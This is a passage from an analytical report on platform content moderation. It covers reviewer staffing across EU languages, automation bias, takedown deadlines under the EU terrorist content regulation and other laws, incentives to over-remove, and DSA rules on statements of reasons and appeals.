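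Total moderator counts also don't show how few people can read some languages. Euronews reported that in the first half of 2024, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and eight for Croatian, who also handled Serbian posts. It had none for Maltese or Irish. TikTok's statement that it covered at least one official language of every EU member state could still be true, because English is an official language in Malta and Ireland.

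Six Estonian-language reviewers who each do 30 productive hours a week supply 180 hours of review. A week has 168 hours, so on average about one person is checking Estonian posts at any time, even if the shifts fit together perfectly. If a political scandal in Tallinn leads to 2,000 flags, that person needs about 33 hours to check them at a minute each. A platform may have 1,000 or more reviewers for English, but they can help only if they trust machine translation to convey the slang and irony that made the posts need human review.

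Other platforms have similar gaps. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, which compared reports by Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube from late 2024 and early 2025, found very limited capacity for the less widely spoken EU languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the staffing of six platforms with estimates of how much people post in each language. It found that some smaller platforms have no moderators for the national languages of millions of EU users, and that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, which are widely spoken outside Europe, get far fewer moderators per unit of content than English.

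Tonneau and colleagues simulated the moderation of hate speech on Twitter. Software ranked tweets, and moderators, in the numbers Twitter reported, reviewed them from the top. Averaged over six languages, this prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hateful tweets. It prevented a meaningful share in English, French and German, but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese practically unmoderated. About 1,000 moderators were enough for a large reduction in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many because there were more tweets and the software ranked them less well.

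### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside vendors for enforcement as its newer AI systems took over (Meta, 2026). These vendors include Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In May, Meta announced that it would cut 8,000 jobs, some of them in the integrity teams that deal with abuse and disinformation, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

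By November, Meta employees were describing "skeleton teams" to the *Guardian*. Some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the passage quoted by Heer (2026) in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*. Harrison Dupré adds that one employee tried to raise a problem with certain teams and found that they no longer existed. These accounts come from a few insiders at a company that was laying people off, and Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional. However, the fall in its reported EU headcount fits what they described.

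The effect of the cuts on users is less clear. APC expects the worst effects in South Asia, where Meta's teams were already thin and online abuse has led to violence before, and it cites Twitter as a warning. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and dismantled much of its trust and safety operation, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that the use of derogatory terms for gay men rose by 58% and for transgender people by 62%. But Musk also let suspended users return and openly treated moderation as censorship, so we can't attribute the rise to staffing alone.

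TikTok, by contrast, removed 15% more EU content under its guidelines in the first half of 2025 than in the previous period, with fewer moderators, according to Social Media Today. But the count doesn't show how many removals were correct, and a platform can also remove more by replacing reviewers with a cruder filter.

### How far reviewers agree

The value of human review depends on how well people judge posts, and they often disagree on hard ones. To measure hate speech, Tonneau and colleagues asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Three people judged each tweet independently, using Twitter's own definition of hateful conduct. They agreed only moderately on what was hateful, and agreed most about the more extreme cases. Since the labelers were already trained native speakers, a platform can't expect better hiring to remove such disagreement.

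Plain percentages make agreement look better than it is when violations are rare. Imagine two reviewers who each look at the same 1,000 posts and flag 50. They both flag 20 of the same posts, each flags another 30 that the other does not, and both clear the remaining 920. They agree on 94% of the posts. But if each had flagged 50 posts at random, they would still have agreed on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

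kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is 0.37, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The low figure fits what a post's author would experience, since the reviewers agreed on only 20 of the 80 posts that at least one of them flagged.

Specialists have similar trouble when the rule itself is vague, and a reviewer with a minute per post is unlikely to do better. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) interviewed 62 experts on the EU's regulation on terrorist content, including law enforcement officers and platform staff. It found that the authorities who apply the regulation struggle to distinguish "glorification" of terrorism from permissible radical opinions.

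Having more people review each post improves accuracy if they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer judges 85% of hard posts correctly and their errors are independent. A majority of three is then right 94% of the time. The platform can get the same result with fewer reviews by calling in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree, which takes about 2.3 reviews per post on average instead of three. But if all three misread a phrase because none of them knows the dialect, the extra votes don't correct the mistake. Meta says its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people, but it is unclear what that means if the "correct" answer is itself only a majority opinion.

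### Time, context and distress

Reviewers make some errors because they see a post without its context. A reviewer who sees "they should all be shot" without the rest of the thread can't tell whether the author means it or is quoting a politician in disgust. The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested also mistook tweets that quoted hate in order to discuss it for hateful ones. Reviewers can avoid this mistake by reading the thread and the author's other posts, but that takes time. At three minutes per item, checking the 947,500 flags would take about 7,900 reviewers on duty.

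A manager who is short of staff can instead allow 30 seconds per decision, which halves the number of reviewers needed to about 1,300. The queue gets shorter immediately, but the additional mistakes show up only if someone reviews the decisions again, so a rushed team can look efficient in the short run.

The material also wears reviewers out. Harrison Dupré notes that Meta long outsourced review to workers in Kenya, where its partner, Sama, has been called a "sweatshop" over its treatment of poorly paid staff. X says its reviewers get extensive training, refresher courses and "wellness initiatives", but we can't tell from this how well the reviewers are. Protecting reviewers properly reduces how much each one can check. If people who review graphic violence do four productive hours a day instead of six, the platform needs 50% more of them to do the same work.

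Moderators' distress is also one of the better arguments for automation, and Meta says it wants software to take over tasks such as repetitive reviews of graphic content. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur as saying that people disapprove when moderators are traumatized, then complain about lost jobs and accountability when AI replaces them. Heer accepts that Meta will be criticized either way but blames its decision to grow so large, because no combination of people and software handles that volume of content well.

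### When the software has already suggested an answer

A review tool can show the reviewer the classifier's score, the rule the post was flagged for breaking and a suggested penalty. This saves time, but it encourages automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement would have been better.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among the very experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

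Those percentages for radiologists can't be carried over to content moderators, but most of the differences between the two groups would seem to make moderators more likely to defer to automated suggestions. Moderators have less training and perhaps a minute per case. A good classifier is also wrong less often than the suggestions in the experiment were, and it is easy to stop checking after a hundred correct suggestions in a row.

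Ordinary statistics make it hard to tell how often reviewers defer to the software. Suppose software recommends removing 1,000 posts and is wrong about 100 of them, and reviewers reject 20 of the recommendations. Reviewers have then approved at least 80 wrong recommendations, but the 98% approval rate could be mistaken for evidence that the software is excellent. To measure deference, a platform can hide the recommendations from some reviewers at random and compare their decisions with those of the others. It can also include test posts with recommendations it knows are wrong, and count how many the reviewers catch.

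Overall accuracy is as poor a measure of reviewers as it is of classifiers. In the invented queue of posts that software was unsure about, only 11% broke a rule, so a reviewer who cleared every post without reading it would be right 89% of the time.

### Deciding, confirming, sampling and labelling

Companies can mean very different things when they say that people review their decisions. The invented platform removed 400,000 posts a day automatically, 8,000 of them wrongly. This table shows what different kinds of review would do about those 8,000, assuming reviewers made no mistakes except where the table mentions deference.

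| Role | What the reviewer does | Reviewers on duty | Wrong removals caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | Judges each post for 60 seconds before anything happens to it | about 1,100 | 8,000 |
| Confirms | Approves or rejects the software's recommendation in 15 seconds | about 280 | Fewer, depending on how much the reviewer defers |
| Samples | Judges 3,000 randomly chosen removals afterwards | 8 or 9 | about 60 |
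| Labels | Classifies posts as training examples | As many as the platform likes | None directly |

Eight or nine people can check 3,000 randomly chosen removals a day, which is enough to estimate an error rate of about 2% to within half a percentage point. But 7,940 of the 8,000 authors whose posts were wrongly removed get no help from them that day. The reviewers' labels may help future authors if the next version of the classifier learns from them.

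A moderation decision is automated unless a reviewer decides first. A reviewer who confirms the system's decision may be doing the same job more quickly or may be approving it without checking, and you can't tell which from the job title. Meta says that people will "remain at the center" of its approach, but much of the work it describes is designing, training, overseeing and evaluating AI systems. Its examples of decisions that people will help make are appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

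### A small, well-chosen share

Platforms can't have people check everything, but they don't need to, because software that makes poor moderation decisions may still be good at choosing what people should review.

Tonneau and colleagues found that only 0.29% of tweets were hateful. No score threshold gave both high precision and high recall, and many of the highest-scoring tweets were merely rude. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so reviewers who checked that 3.2% would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 if they picked tweets at random. GPT-5.1, a large language model, caught most of the hateful tweets but also flagged far too many others.

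They then ranked tweets by early engagement as well, so that reviewers would reach the widely seen ones first. At $20 an hour, adjusted for local purchasing power, preventing 80% of exposure to hate in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. In German it would have cost about $21 million a year. Both figures are well below the maximum fines under the British and German laws they used for comparison. For all eight languages together, the cost would have been 7.9% of revenue, a large amount for one kind of violation.

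The study concludes that the technology is good enough and that hate stays online because of how platforms spend their money. The argument about staffing is convincing. Twitter left about 80% of the hateful tweets up for at least five months, and those that openly called for violence were no more likely to disappear than the rest. A queue that was a few days behind can't explain this. The comparison with fines is weaker, because a company weighs the fine it expects to pay and regulators seldom impose the maximum. The study partly concedes this when it says that enforcement has lagged. The simulation also uses engagement as a stand-in for views, and the data predate Musk's takeover.

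Meta's figures suggest that it, too, could have people review all its restrictions on content. Facebook and Instagram together filed about 237 million statements for action taken on their own initiative in the second half of 2025, and Trujillo and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of Meta's statements concerned accounts. That leaves at most 59 million restrictions on posts and other content, or about 322,000 a day. At a minute each, reviewing them all would take about 900 reviewers on duty each day. Meta would need to employ about 1,250 people to fill those shifts, and it still has 5,900 reviewers for the EU. This estimate excludes flagged posts that stay up and assumes that reviewers who know the right languages are always on shift.

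The violations that most need human judgement are also a small part of the total. According to the figures in Meta (2025), Facebook removed about 16,600 posts a day in the EU for hateful conduct, bullying, and violence and incitement in the first half of 2025. If a reviewer spent three minutes on each, Facebook would need about 140 reviewers on duty. Even if reviewers had to read nine flagged posts to find each violation, as in the invented queue, about 1,250 would be enough.

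## Can human review be the main control when the law allows only hours?

With enough reviewers, a platform can have people check the posts that most need judgement, but this prevents little harm if most of the audience has already seen the post. Several laws therefore give platforms only hours to take content down, and one allows a single hour. A short deadline also limits how carefully reviewers can examine a post before deciding whether to remove it.

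### How early the views arrive

Suppose a post's views have a half-life of h hours. Half of all the views it will ever get arrive in the first h hours, half of the remainder in the next h hours, and so on. The share that has arrived by time t is then

share of views = 1 − 2^(−t/h).

With a half-life of two hours, 29% of the views arrive within one hour, 65% within three hours and nearly all within a day.

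Shortly after Twitter began to publish view counts, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan measured how quickly tweets collect views (*The Half-Life of a Tweet*, 2023). They recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets 1,000 times over eleven hours, and once more after 24 hours. The median tweet collected half of its first day's views in 79.5 minutes. In another sample, views per second peaked 72 seconds after posting.

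Half-lives are longer on other platforms. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. The table applies the formula to these figures and to the median for Twitter.

| Platform | Views after 1 hour | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 41% | 79% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
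| Facebook | 33% | 70% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Instagram | 3% | 10% | 56% | 81% |
| YouTube | 0.3% | 1% | 8% | 15% |

The half-lives are rough. Schneider and Rizoiu quote an estimate of 24 minutes for Twitter, less than a third of the measured median. The formula also underestimates both how many views come early and how many come days later. Pfeffer and colleagues found that a typical tweet had about 27% of its first day's views after 20 minutes, where the formula gives 16%. About one tweet in twenty then increased its views by more than half between the first day and the third.

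Even so, the differences between platforms are large enough to matter for the law. On Twitter, a delay of three hours loses most of the benefit of removal, while on YouTube a reviewer could take two days to remove an ordinary video and still prevent about 85% of its views. None of the deadlines discussed below accounts for these differences.

### Late removal and late clocks

Removal can also prevent the posts that a harmful post would have inspired. In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, each harmful post leads on average to n more, and each of those to another n, with n below 1. One post therefore produces a family of 1/(1 − n) posts, counting itself. If the platform deletes every harmful post after a fixed delay, each has time to produce only a smaller number, m, and the family shrinks to 1/(1 − m). The share of harm prevented is

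(n − m) / (1 − m).

Suppose deletion comes so late that it prevents only a tenth of each post's direct offspring. If n is 0.75, then m is 0.675, and the whole family shrinks by 23%. If n is 0.44, it shrinks by 7%. Late removal reduces the spread of highly contagious content by a larger percentage because each post it prevents would have had more descendants.

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022. At typical values for each topic, removal after 24 hours prevented 29% of the harm for tweets tagged #climatescam, but 13% for those tagged #americafirst or #americansfirst. The platform would have had to act within 2.2 hours to prevent 20% in the second group. These percentages are probably too high, because the model assumes that the platform finds every harmful descendant of a tweet and deletes it just as quickly. The tweets also came from political arguments,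 where much of what people post is lawful. The paper treats 24 hours as the DSA's deadline, but the DSA only requires platforms to act "expeditiously" and doesn't specify a number of hours.

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts and found a similar pattern. When illegal posts stayed up for less than nine hours on average, removal prevented at least 95% of their spread. When they stayed up for a day on average, it prevented only about 60% of views. The exact hours are less reliable than the general pattern, because the decay formula implies that a tweet has already had 99% of its views after nine hours.

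The same study shows why a legal deadline may achieve much less than these models suggest. It compared the posting and removal dates of content that five platforms had called illegal in their statements of reasons from 2024. The expected delay was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. Yet most platforms report a median response time of under 24 hours after being notified. Most of the delay seems to come before the notice, and the legal deadline only starts to run once the platform receives it.

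YouTube's figure warrants some caution because more than 90% of its statements concerned copyright. For hate speech, YouTube's expected delay was 12 days. The sample also probably leaves out many illegal posts that software caught immediately, because platforms file so few statements under the law.

By the decay formula, if a post has been up for d hours when the order arrives and the host takes another T hours to act, removal prevents a share of 2^(−(d + T)/h) of the views. With a half-life h of two hours, removal one hour after publication prevents 71%. If an authority needs a day to find the post and prepare its order, only about 0.02% of the views are still to come, so the host's speed makes little difference.

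Livestreamed attacks make the best case for a very short deadline. In March 2019, a gunman who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, streamed part of the attack on Facebook. The company said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of those during upload. To review 1.5 million copies in a day at a minute each, Facebook would have needed more than 1,000 people working at all times. People identified the video, and matching software applied their decision to the copies. Facebook also removed edited versions that showed nothing graphic, so it did not have to judge why each person had shared one.

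### The one-hour order

Two years after Christchurch, the EU adopted its regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since 2022. It lets a national authority order any hosting service that operates in the EU to take down terrorist content within an hour. The authority may be a police force, a media regulator or another public body, and FRA found that only a few member states involve a court.

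The authority first decides whether the material meets the legal definition. The regulation exempts material shared for education, journalism, art, research or the prevention of terrorism. If the authority has never sent the host an order before, it must explain the procedure at least 12 hours in advance. Once the host receives the order, it has one hour to remove the content or block it throughout the EU.

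A host may delay complying only if the order contains a manifest error or a technical problem prevents compliance. It can't refuse because it thinks the post is satire or journalism, but it can argue that afterwards in the courts of the country that issued the order.

If a removal order comes from another country, the host's home authority gets a copy. That authority has 72 hours to examine the order on its own initiative, and the host has 48 hours to request an examination, according to *Evaluatie Uitvoeringswet verordening terroristische online inhoud*, an evaluation of how the Netherlands applies the regulation. The one-hour deadline still applies, so the content is normally offline while the home authority considers whether the order was lawful.

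If a host receives two or more final orders within twelve months, the authority in its home country can declare it "exposed" to terrorist content. The host must then take "specific measures" against such content. It can choose the measures, but the authority can demand more if they don't work well enough. A company that persistently fails to meet the one-hour deadline can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

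### A few orders a day

EU countries issued more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026, according to a European Commission evaluation reported in The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). Authorities started slowly, and by the end of 2023 the European Commission (2024) knew of at least 349 orders, from six countries. The later total averages fewer than three orders a day across the EU, where Facebook alone restricts about a million posts and accounts a day.

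People can handle that many orders. The Dutch authority issued about 330 in 2024 and 2025, about a fifth of the EU total, and hosts met the deadline for almost all of them, according to WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026). In Germany, the federal criminal police (BKA) issued 245 orders in 2025, and hosts carried out 243, according to the *Transparency Report as per Article 8 of the Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026) from the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator that enforces the regulation against hosts based in Germany.

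Most of the human judgement takes place before the host hears about the post. In the Netherlands, specialists search for terrorist content by hand. Several people usually assess each item, and they explicitly consider freedom of expression. The specialists also ask the police whether removal would disrupt an investigation. This is far more care than a platform's reviewer can take in a minute or so. About three-quarters of the items the specialists flag never lead to an order, either because the content falls into a legal grey area or because it has already disappeared.

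The WODC evaluation found that the main delay came before the order, during the legal assessment, paperwork and consultation with the police. The authority has no automated detection tools and finds little outside office hours.

German orders can start even later because the BKA usually begins with a referral, a non-binding request for a host to check the content against its own rules. If the content is terrorist, the BKA checks after two working days whether it is still online and, if so, sends an order. Referrals rose from 7,240 in 2023 to 29,792 in 2025, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026), and hosts removed or blocked the content in 93% of the 2025 cases. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026), orders fell by about half between 2024 and 2025 because hosts had already taken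 down more content after referrals.

A one-hour deadline that begins after two working days is almost pointless for a post that spreads quickly. Removal may still be worthwhile for material that people look up for years, such as a bomb-making manual, but then giving the host a few extra hours to read it would do little harm. Some authorities seem to accept longer delays in practice. Officials told FRA that certain hosts had taken up to a couple of days to comply, and some officials considered 24 hours acceptable.

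### What is left for the host to decide

The host plays a small part in this process. One company told FRA that it always removes the content first and reviews it afterwards. Another had not yet received an order but said it would tend to trust the authority. Some large companies try to check the content first, but an expert at one of them said the company often has questions about an order and mostly has to remove the content before getting an answer. Authorities sometimes collect several items and send the orders together, which leaves the host one hour for the whole batch.

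The Dutch and German figures therefore show that a host can carry out a few hundred orders on time after officials have assessed the posts. They don't show that the host's own reviewers could assess a few hundred posts within an hour of first seeing them, let alone every terrorist post that people upload. Human review can be the main control over removal orders, but the authority has to do it. If the authority makes a mistake, the deadline leaves the host no time to correct it before removing the post.

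Such mistakes do happen. In 2025, the BKA received objections to six of its 245 orders (2.4%) and withdrew all six. The German report doesn't say what was wrong with them. No one objected to the other 239, so they remain untested. FRA recommends that hosts with a well-founded doubt about an order be able to challenge it before they remove the content.

The "specific measures" reach far more posts than the orders do. In 2025, hosts in Germany received about 70 orders, 42 from the BKA and 28 from other countries. Hosts reporting to the Bundesnetzagentur removed 10,562 items under specific measures in the same year, about 150 for every order. They use keyword lists, hash matching, image recognition and self-learning filters, along with moderators who check items that software rates as high-risk. The report does not separate removals that software made alone from those that people approved.

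Authorities can also find that an exposed host isn't doing enough. The Bundesnetzagentur opened a case against one German host in 2023 and at first considered its measures suitable. Terrorist content later increased again, and the host had to modernise its measures. In 2025 the regulator judged another host's measures inadequate and ordered it to improve them. The regulation requires hosts to protect lawful speech when they take such measures. But officials can find a terrorist video that a filter missed much more easily than a lawful video it removed, and only the missed video looks like a reason to demand a stricter filter.

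By June 2026, the Dutch authority had not declared any host exposed, partly because it had no clear framework for judging the measures that would follow. The WODC evaluation calls this a missed opportunity and recommends that the authority develop such a framework. If it does, a process that now depends on careful manual assessment will lead to more automated decisions.

### When the platform has to judge

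Other rules set the clock running when a user complains, so the platform has to make the first judgement itself.

| Rule | Time allowed | What starts the clock | Who judges the content first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | 1 hour | An authority's order | The authority |
| India's rules, as amended in February 2026 | 3 hours, down from 36 | A court order or government notice | The court or the government |
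| EU code on hate speech (voluntary) | 24 hours for most notices | A notice from a user or organisation | The platform |
| Germany's NetzDG (before the DSA) | 24 hours if obviously illegal, otherwise usually 7 days | A user's complaint | The platform |
| US Take It Down Act | 48 hours | A request from the person depicted | The platform |

India's deadline resembles the EU's one-hour order in that a platform that receives a notice does not have to decide whether the post is illegal. A 36-hour deadline gave the platform's lawyers time to read a doubtful notice and query it, but a three-hour deadline may pass before they reach the office if the notice arrives at night.

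When the platform has to judge, a shorter deadline reduces the number of notices its reviewers can check in time. If one reviewer is always at work and spends three minutes on each notice, the platform can check 20 notices that arrive at once under a one-hour deadline, 60 under a three-hour one and 480 under a 24-hour one. The team in the earlier example, which needed five hours to review a burst of posts, would miss a three-hour deadline but could meet a 24-hour one.

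Human reviewers can handle the number of notices that arrive on an ordinary day. Facebook received 654,000 notices of illegal content in the EU in the first half of 2025, or about 3,600 a day. If each took three minutes, about 30 reviewers on duty could check them all. Yet Facebook took a median of 9.2 hours to act on such notices, so it would have missed a three-hour deadline more than half the time.

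The difficulty is having the right person available at the right hour. As with TikTok's Estonian team, a platform needs about six people to keep one reviewer on duty around the clock. Doing this in all 24 official EU languages would take about 135 people. Meta or TikTok could afford that, although one reviewer per language would be overwhelmed whenever notices surged. A start-up with two employees can't keep even one reviewer on duty around the clock. An expert from a hosting company told FRA that start-ups were very unlikely to meet any deadline under 24 hours.

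Schneider and Rizoiu are more confident, concluding that platforms have enough people to comply with the DSA. They cite estimates from 2020 that Facebook had 15,000 moderators and that each moderator at the large platforms handled 600 to 800 claims a day. But a moderator with six productive hours a day would have only 27 to 36 seconds for each claim. That might be enough to recognise a beheading video, but it is too short to assess a disputed claim of defamation.

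A 24-hour target seems achievable for a modest number of notices. In a test under the EU's hate speech code, TikTok received 362 notices. Within 24 hours, it reviewed 88.7% of those sent through designated channels and 90.1% of those sent through ordinary ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published TikTok's assessment under Code of Conduct* (2026). The removal rates differed more, at 83.8% for the designated channels and 67.7% for the ordinary ones. The two sets of notices may have differed, but TikTok may also have treated them differently despite reviewing them at similar speeds.

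These results also don't show that people did the reviewing, because a platform can meet a short deadline by letting a classifier decide the cases. When HateAid tested TikTok, many decisions arrived after exactly 30 minutes, which may mean that software made them.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives a platform 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person it shows or someone acting for them. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The law covers both real images and realistic fakes. Speed matters to the victim because each additional viewer may save the image. The 48-hour limit still leaves enough time for a human reviewer to look at most requests.

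A human reviewer may be unable to tell whether an image should be removed, because the image does not show whether the person in it consented to its publication. Even with a week to decide, the reviewer might have only the requester's word. The platform then needs a rule about whom to believe, and the law gives it an incentive to believe the requester. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties from a platform that fails to remove an image, while a platform that removes one in good faith is protected even if the publication was lawful.

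### Do deadlines cause over-removal?

In 2020, France's Constitutional Council annulled the main provisions of the Loi Avia. One provision gave hosts an hour to remove terrorist or child abuse material when the administration requested it. Another gave large platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content, such as hate speech, that users had reported. The Council objected that an hour left no time to obtain a judge's decision before the host had to obey, as Truong and colleagues explain. It also reasoned that the 24-hour rule, with its heavy fines, would encourage platforms to remove reported posts whether or not they were obviously illegal.

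The Council based this on the law's incentives, since the provisions had never taken effect and there were no removals to study. To illustrate its reasoning with numbers, suppose a reported post has a 10% chance of being illegal. If the platform leaves up an illegal post, it can expect to lose $500 in fines, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices. If it removes a lawful post, it loses $10 in complaints and goodwill. A human review costs $1 and, for simplicity, is always correct.

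Leaving the post up has an expected cost of $50, and removing it without review costs $9. Reviewing it costs $1, so a platform with enough time will choose review. If the deadline makes review impossible, removing the post is cheaper than leaving it up, but nine out of ten posts removed this way will be lawful. Without review, the platform should remove any post with more than a 2% chance of being illegal, because 10 ÷ (10 + 500) is about 0.02.

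This result also depends on the size of the fine, not just the deadline. If the expected fine were $5 instead of $500, the platform would remove a post without review only if it was more than 67% likely to be illegal. A voluntary 24-hour target therefore creates less pressure than a law with large fines. Legal protection for good-faith removal, as in the United States, makes wrongful removal cheaper for the platform and lowers the threshold further.

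People who work with the EU regulation describe the same incentives. An expert from a hosting company told FRA that a small provider at risk of a fine would enforce more strictly, reasoning "better safe than sorry". Other interviewees thought that hosts might remove lawful posts to avoid being declared exposed, or follow a referral without checking it properly because they expected an order next. FRA does not present its 62 interviews as representative, and they cannot show how many lawful posts hosts removed for these reasons.

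The few measurements that exist don't isolate the effect of a deadline, although one set looks like strong evidence that Germany's NetzDG caused over-removal. Truong and colleagues reproduce these figures from the Future of Free Speech project, which followed comments on Facebook and YouTube in three countries over two weeks in the summer of 2023. In Germany, where the NetzDG still applied, 99.7% of the comments that disappeared from Facebook and 98.9% of those that disappeared from YouTube were lawful.

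But in Sweden, which had no comparable law, 94.6% of the comments that disappeared on each platform were lawful too. On Facebook, 0.6% of all comments disappeared in Germany and 0.5% in Sweden. The difference was larger on YouTube, where 11.5% disappeared in Germany and 4.1% in Sweden, but 7.2% disappeared in France, which had no 24-hour law either. Commenters and page owners may also have deleted comments themselves, and a lawful comment can still be spam or break a platform's rules. Most of the comments that disappeared were lawful, but that would probably be true without any deadline.

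Official records show few complaints under the terrorist content regulation. In 2025, users contested 42 of the 10,562 removals that hosts in Germany made under specific measures, and hosts restored seven items. In 2024, hosts made 16,771 removals, received 141 complaints and restored 20 items, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Transparency Report 2024 on addressing terrorist content online published* (2025). The WODC evaluation found no sign of systematic over-removal in the Netherlands, but nobody had objected to or appealed a Dutch order, so no court had reviewed how the authority applies the definition of terrorist content.

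A low number of complaints is weak evidence that few removals were wrong, especially for this kind of content. FRA found that some people may avoid posting or taking part in public debate because they fear drawing the attention of counterterrorism authorities. The same fear could discourage them from contesting a removal. FRA also concluded that Muslims and Arabic speakers were more likely to lose legitimate posts. By March 2025, about 84% of the orders sent through Europol's platform concerned jihadist content.

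The incentive to over-remove is well established, but its size is unknown. India's cut in the deadline from 36 hours to three would be a good opportunity to measure it. A platform could have reviewers examine random samples of the posts it removed before and after the change, without telling them which period each post came from. If the share of lawful posts rose and the mix of notices had stayed the same, the shorter deadline would be the likely cause.

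### Limiting reach until a person has looked

Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms should remove only obvious cases immediately and reduce the visibility of doubtful ones while people assess them. A law could allow this by setting a short deadline for the temporary measure and a longer one for the final decision. The NetzDG gave platforms some extra time by allowing seven days for less obvious cases.

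The decay formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose an illegal post has a half-life of two hours, software flags it after one hour, and a reviewer reaches it twelve hours later. If it stays fully visible until the reviewer removes it, it gets 99% of its potential views. If the platform removes it when it is flagged, it gets 29%. If the platform instead demotes it at that point, cutting further views by 80% until the review, it gets 43%. Demotion therefore prevents most of the exposure that immediate removal would prevent.

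Demotion is less of a compromise for an innocent author. If the reviewer clears the post and the missed viewers never return, the author loses 56% of the potential audience, compared with 70% if the platform had removed the post and then restored it. Reviewing the post after two hours instead of twelve would halve both losses.

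## What rights of appeal does a person have against an automated decision?

An appeal against an automated decision needs five things to work. The platform has to tell the author that it restricted their post (notice) and why (reasons), and let them submit facts that the software didn't have (a chance to answer). Someone new then has to judge the case (a fresh decision-maker), and if the author is right, the platform has to lift the restriction (a remedy).

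If one of these is missing, the others lose much of their value. The person whose video of a street fight disappeared can point out that their comment condemned the violence only if they know that the platform hid the video and which rule it applied. If the platform answers the appeal by running the same classifier on the same video, it will get the same score, whatever the person wrote.

### What the platform has to tell the user

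Under Article 17 of the DSA, a statement of reasons must identify the restriction, the facts behind it and the law or rule that the post allegedly broke, and explain how the post broke it. The platform must also disclose whether it used software to detect the post or decide on it. The text published by the Council of the European Union requires the reasons to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, so that the user can contest the decision effectively.

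A statement that reads "Your video broke our rules on violence. We used automated means" discloses the automation but gives the author little help with an appeal. If the platform explained that its software flagged the blows in the first ten seconds and did not take the comment into account, the author would know what to argue. Article 17 doesn't require the platform to reveal the score or the threshold. It also doesn't stop the platform from using a language model to write the statement, although such explanations can be unreliable.

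The platform has to name the person who reported the post only where strictly necessary, which protects people who report harassment from retaliation. But someone accused of copyright infringement needs to know who claims to own the work, and someone accused of defamation needs to know whose reputation is at stake.

Demotion is harder to fit into these rules, because Article 17 covers restrictions on "specific items of information". A platform must give the author reasons if it lowers the rank of one video because the video seems to break a rule. But if it changes its ranking formula so that all videos of fights reach fewer people, it probably has to give the public only a general description of how its recommendations work.

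Article 17 also doesn't apply when an authority orders a removal under Article 9 of the DSA. A separate rule then requires the platform to tell the user about the order, the reasons for it and how to challenge it.

### Where the DSA first requires a person

The DSA doesn't require a person to judge a post before the platform restricts it. It first requires human involvement when the user makes an internal complaint. Under Article 20, appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". If nobody complains, software can detect the post, restrict it and write the reasons, and the restriction can last indefinitely.

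Users can complain free of charge for at least six months after the platform informs them of a decision. If the platform never discloses a demotion, the six months never start. People who reported a post as illegal can also complain if the platform left it up. Small companies, with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, must give reasons for their decisions but do not have to run a complaint system.

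If the complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Article 20 sets no deadline in days and doesn't require the platform to lift the restriction while the complaint is pending. It also doesn't require a different reviewer from the one who made the first decision. A different reviewer matters less when software decided alone, since any person who looks at the post will be new to it.

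The chance to answer depends heavily on how the form is designed. Article 20 requires a system that lets users make precise and substantiated complaints. In October 2025, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram fell short of this because their appeal systems didn't appear to let users add explanations or evidence. A button marked "request review" only gets the author a second look at the same information, but the appeal may depend on something the video doesn't show. The law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* advised platforms to remove unnecessary steps from their appeals and set clear timelines.

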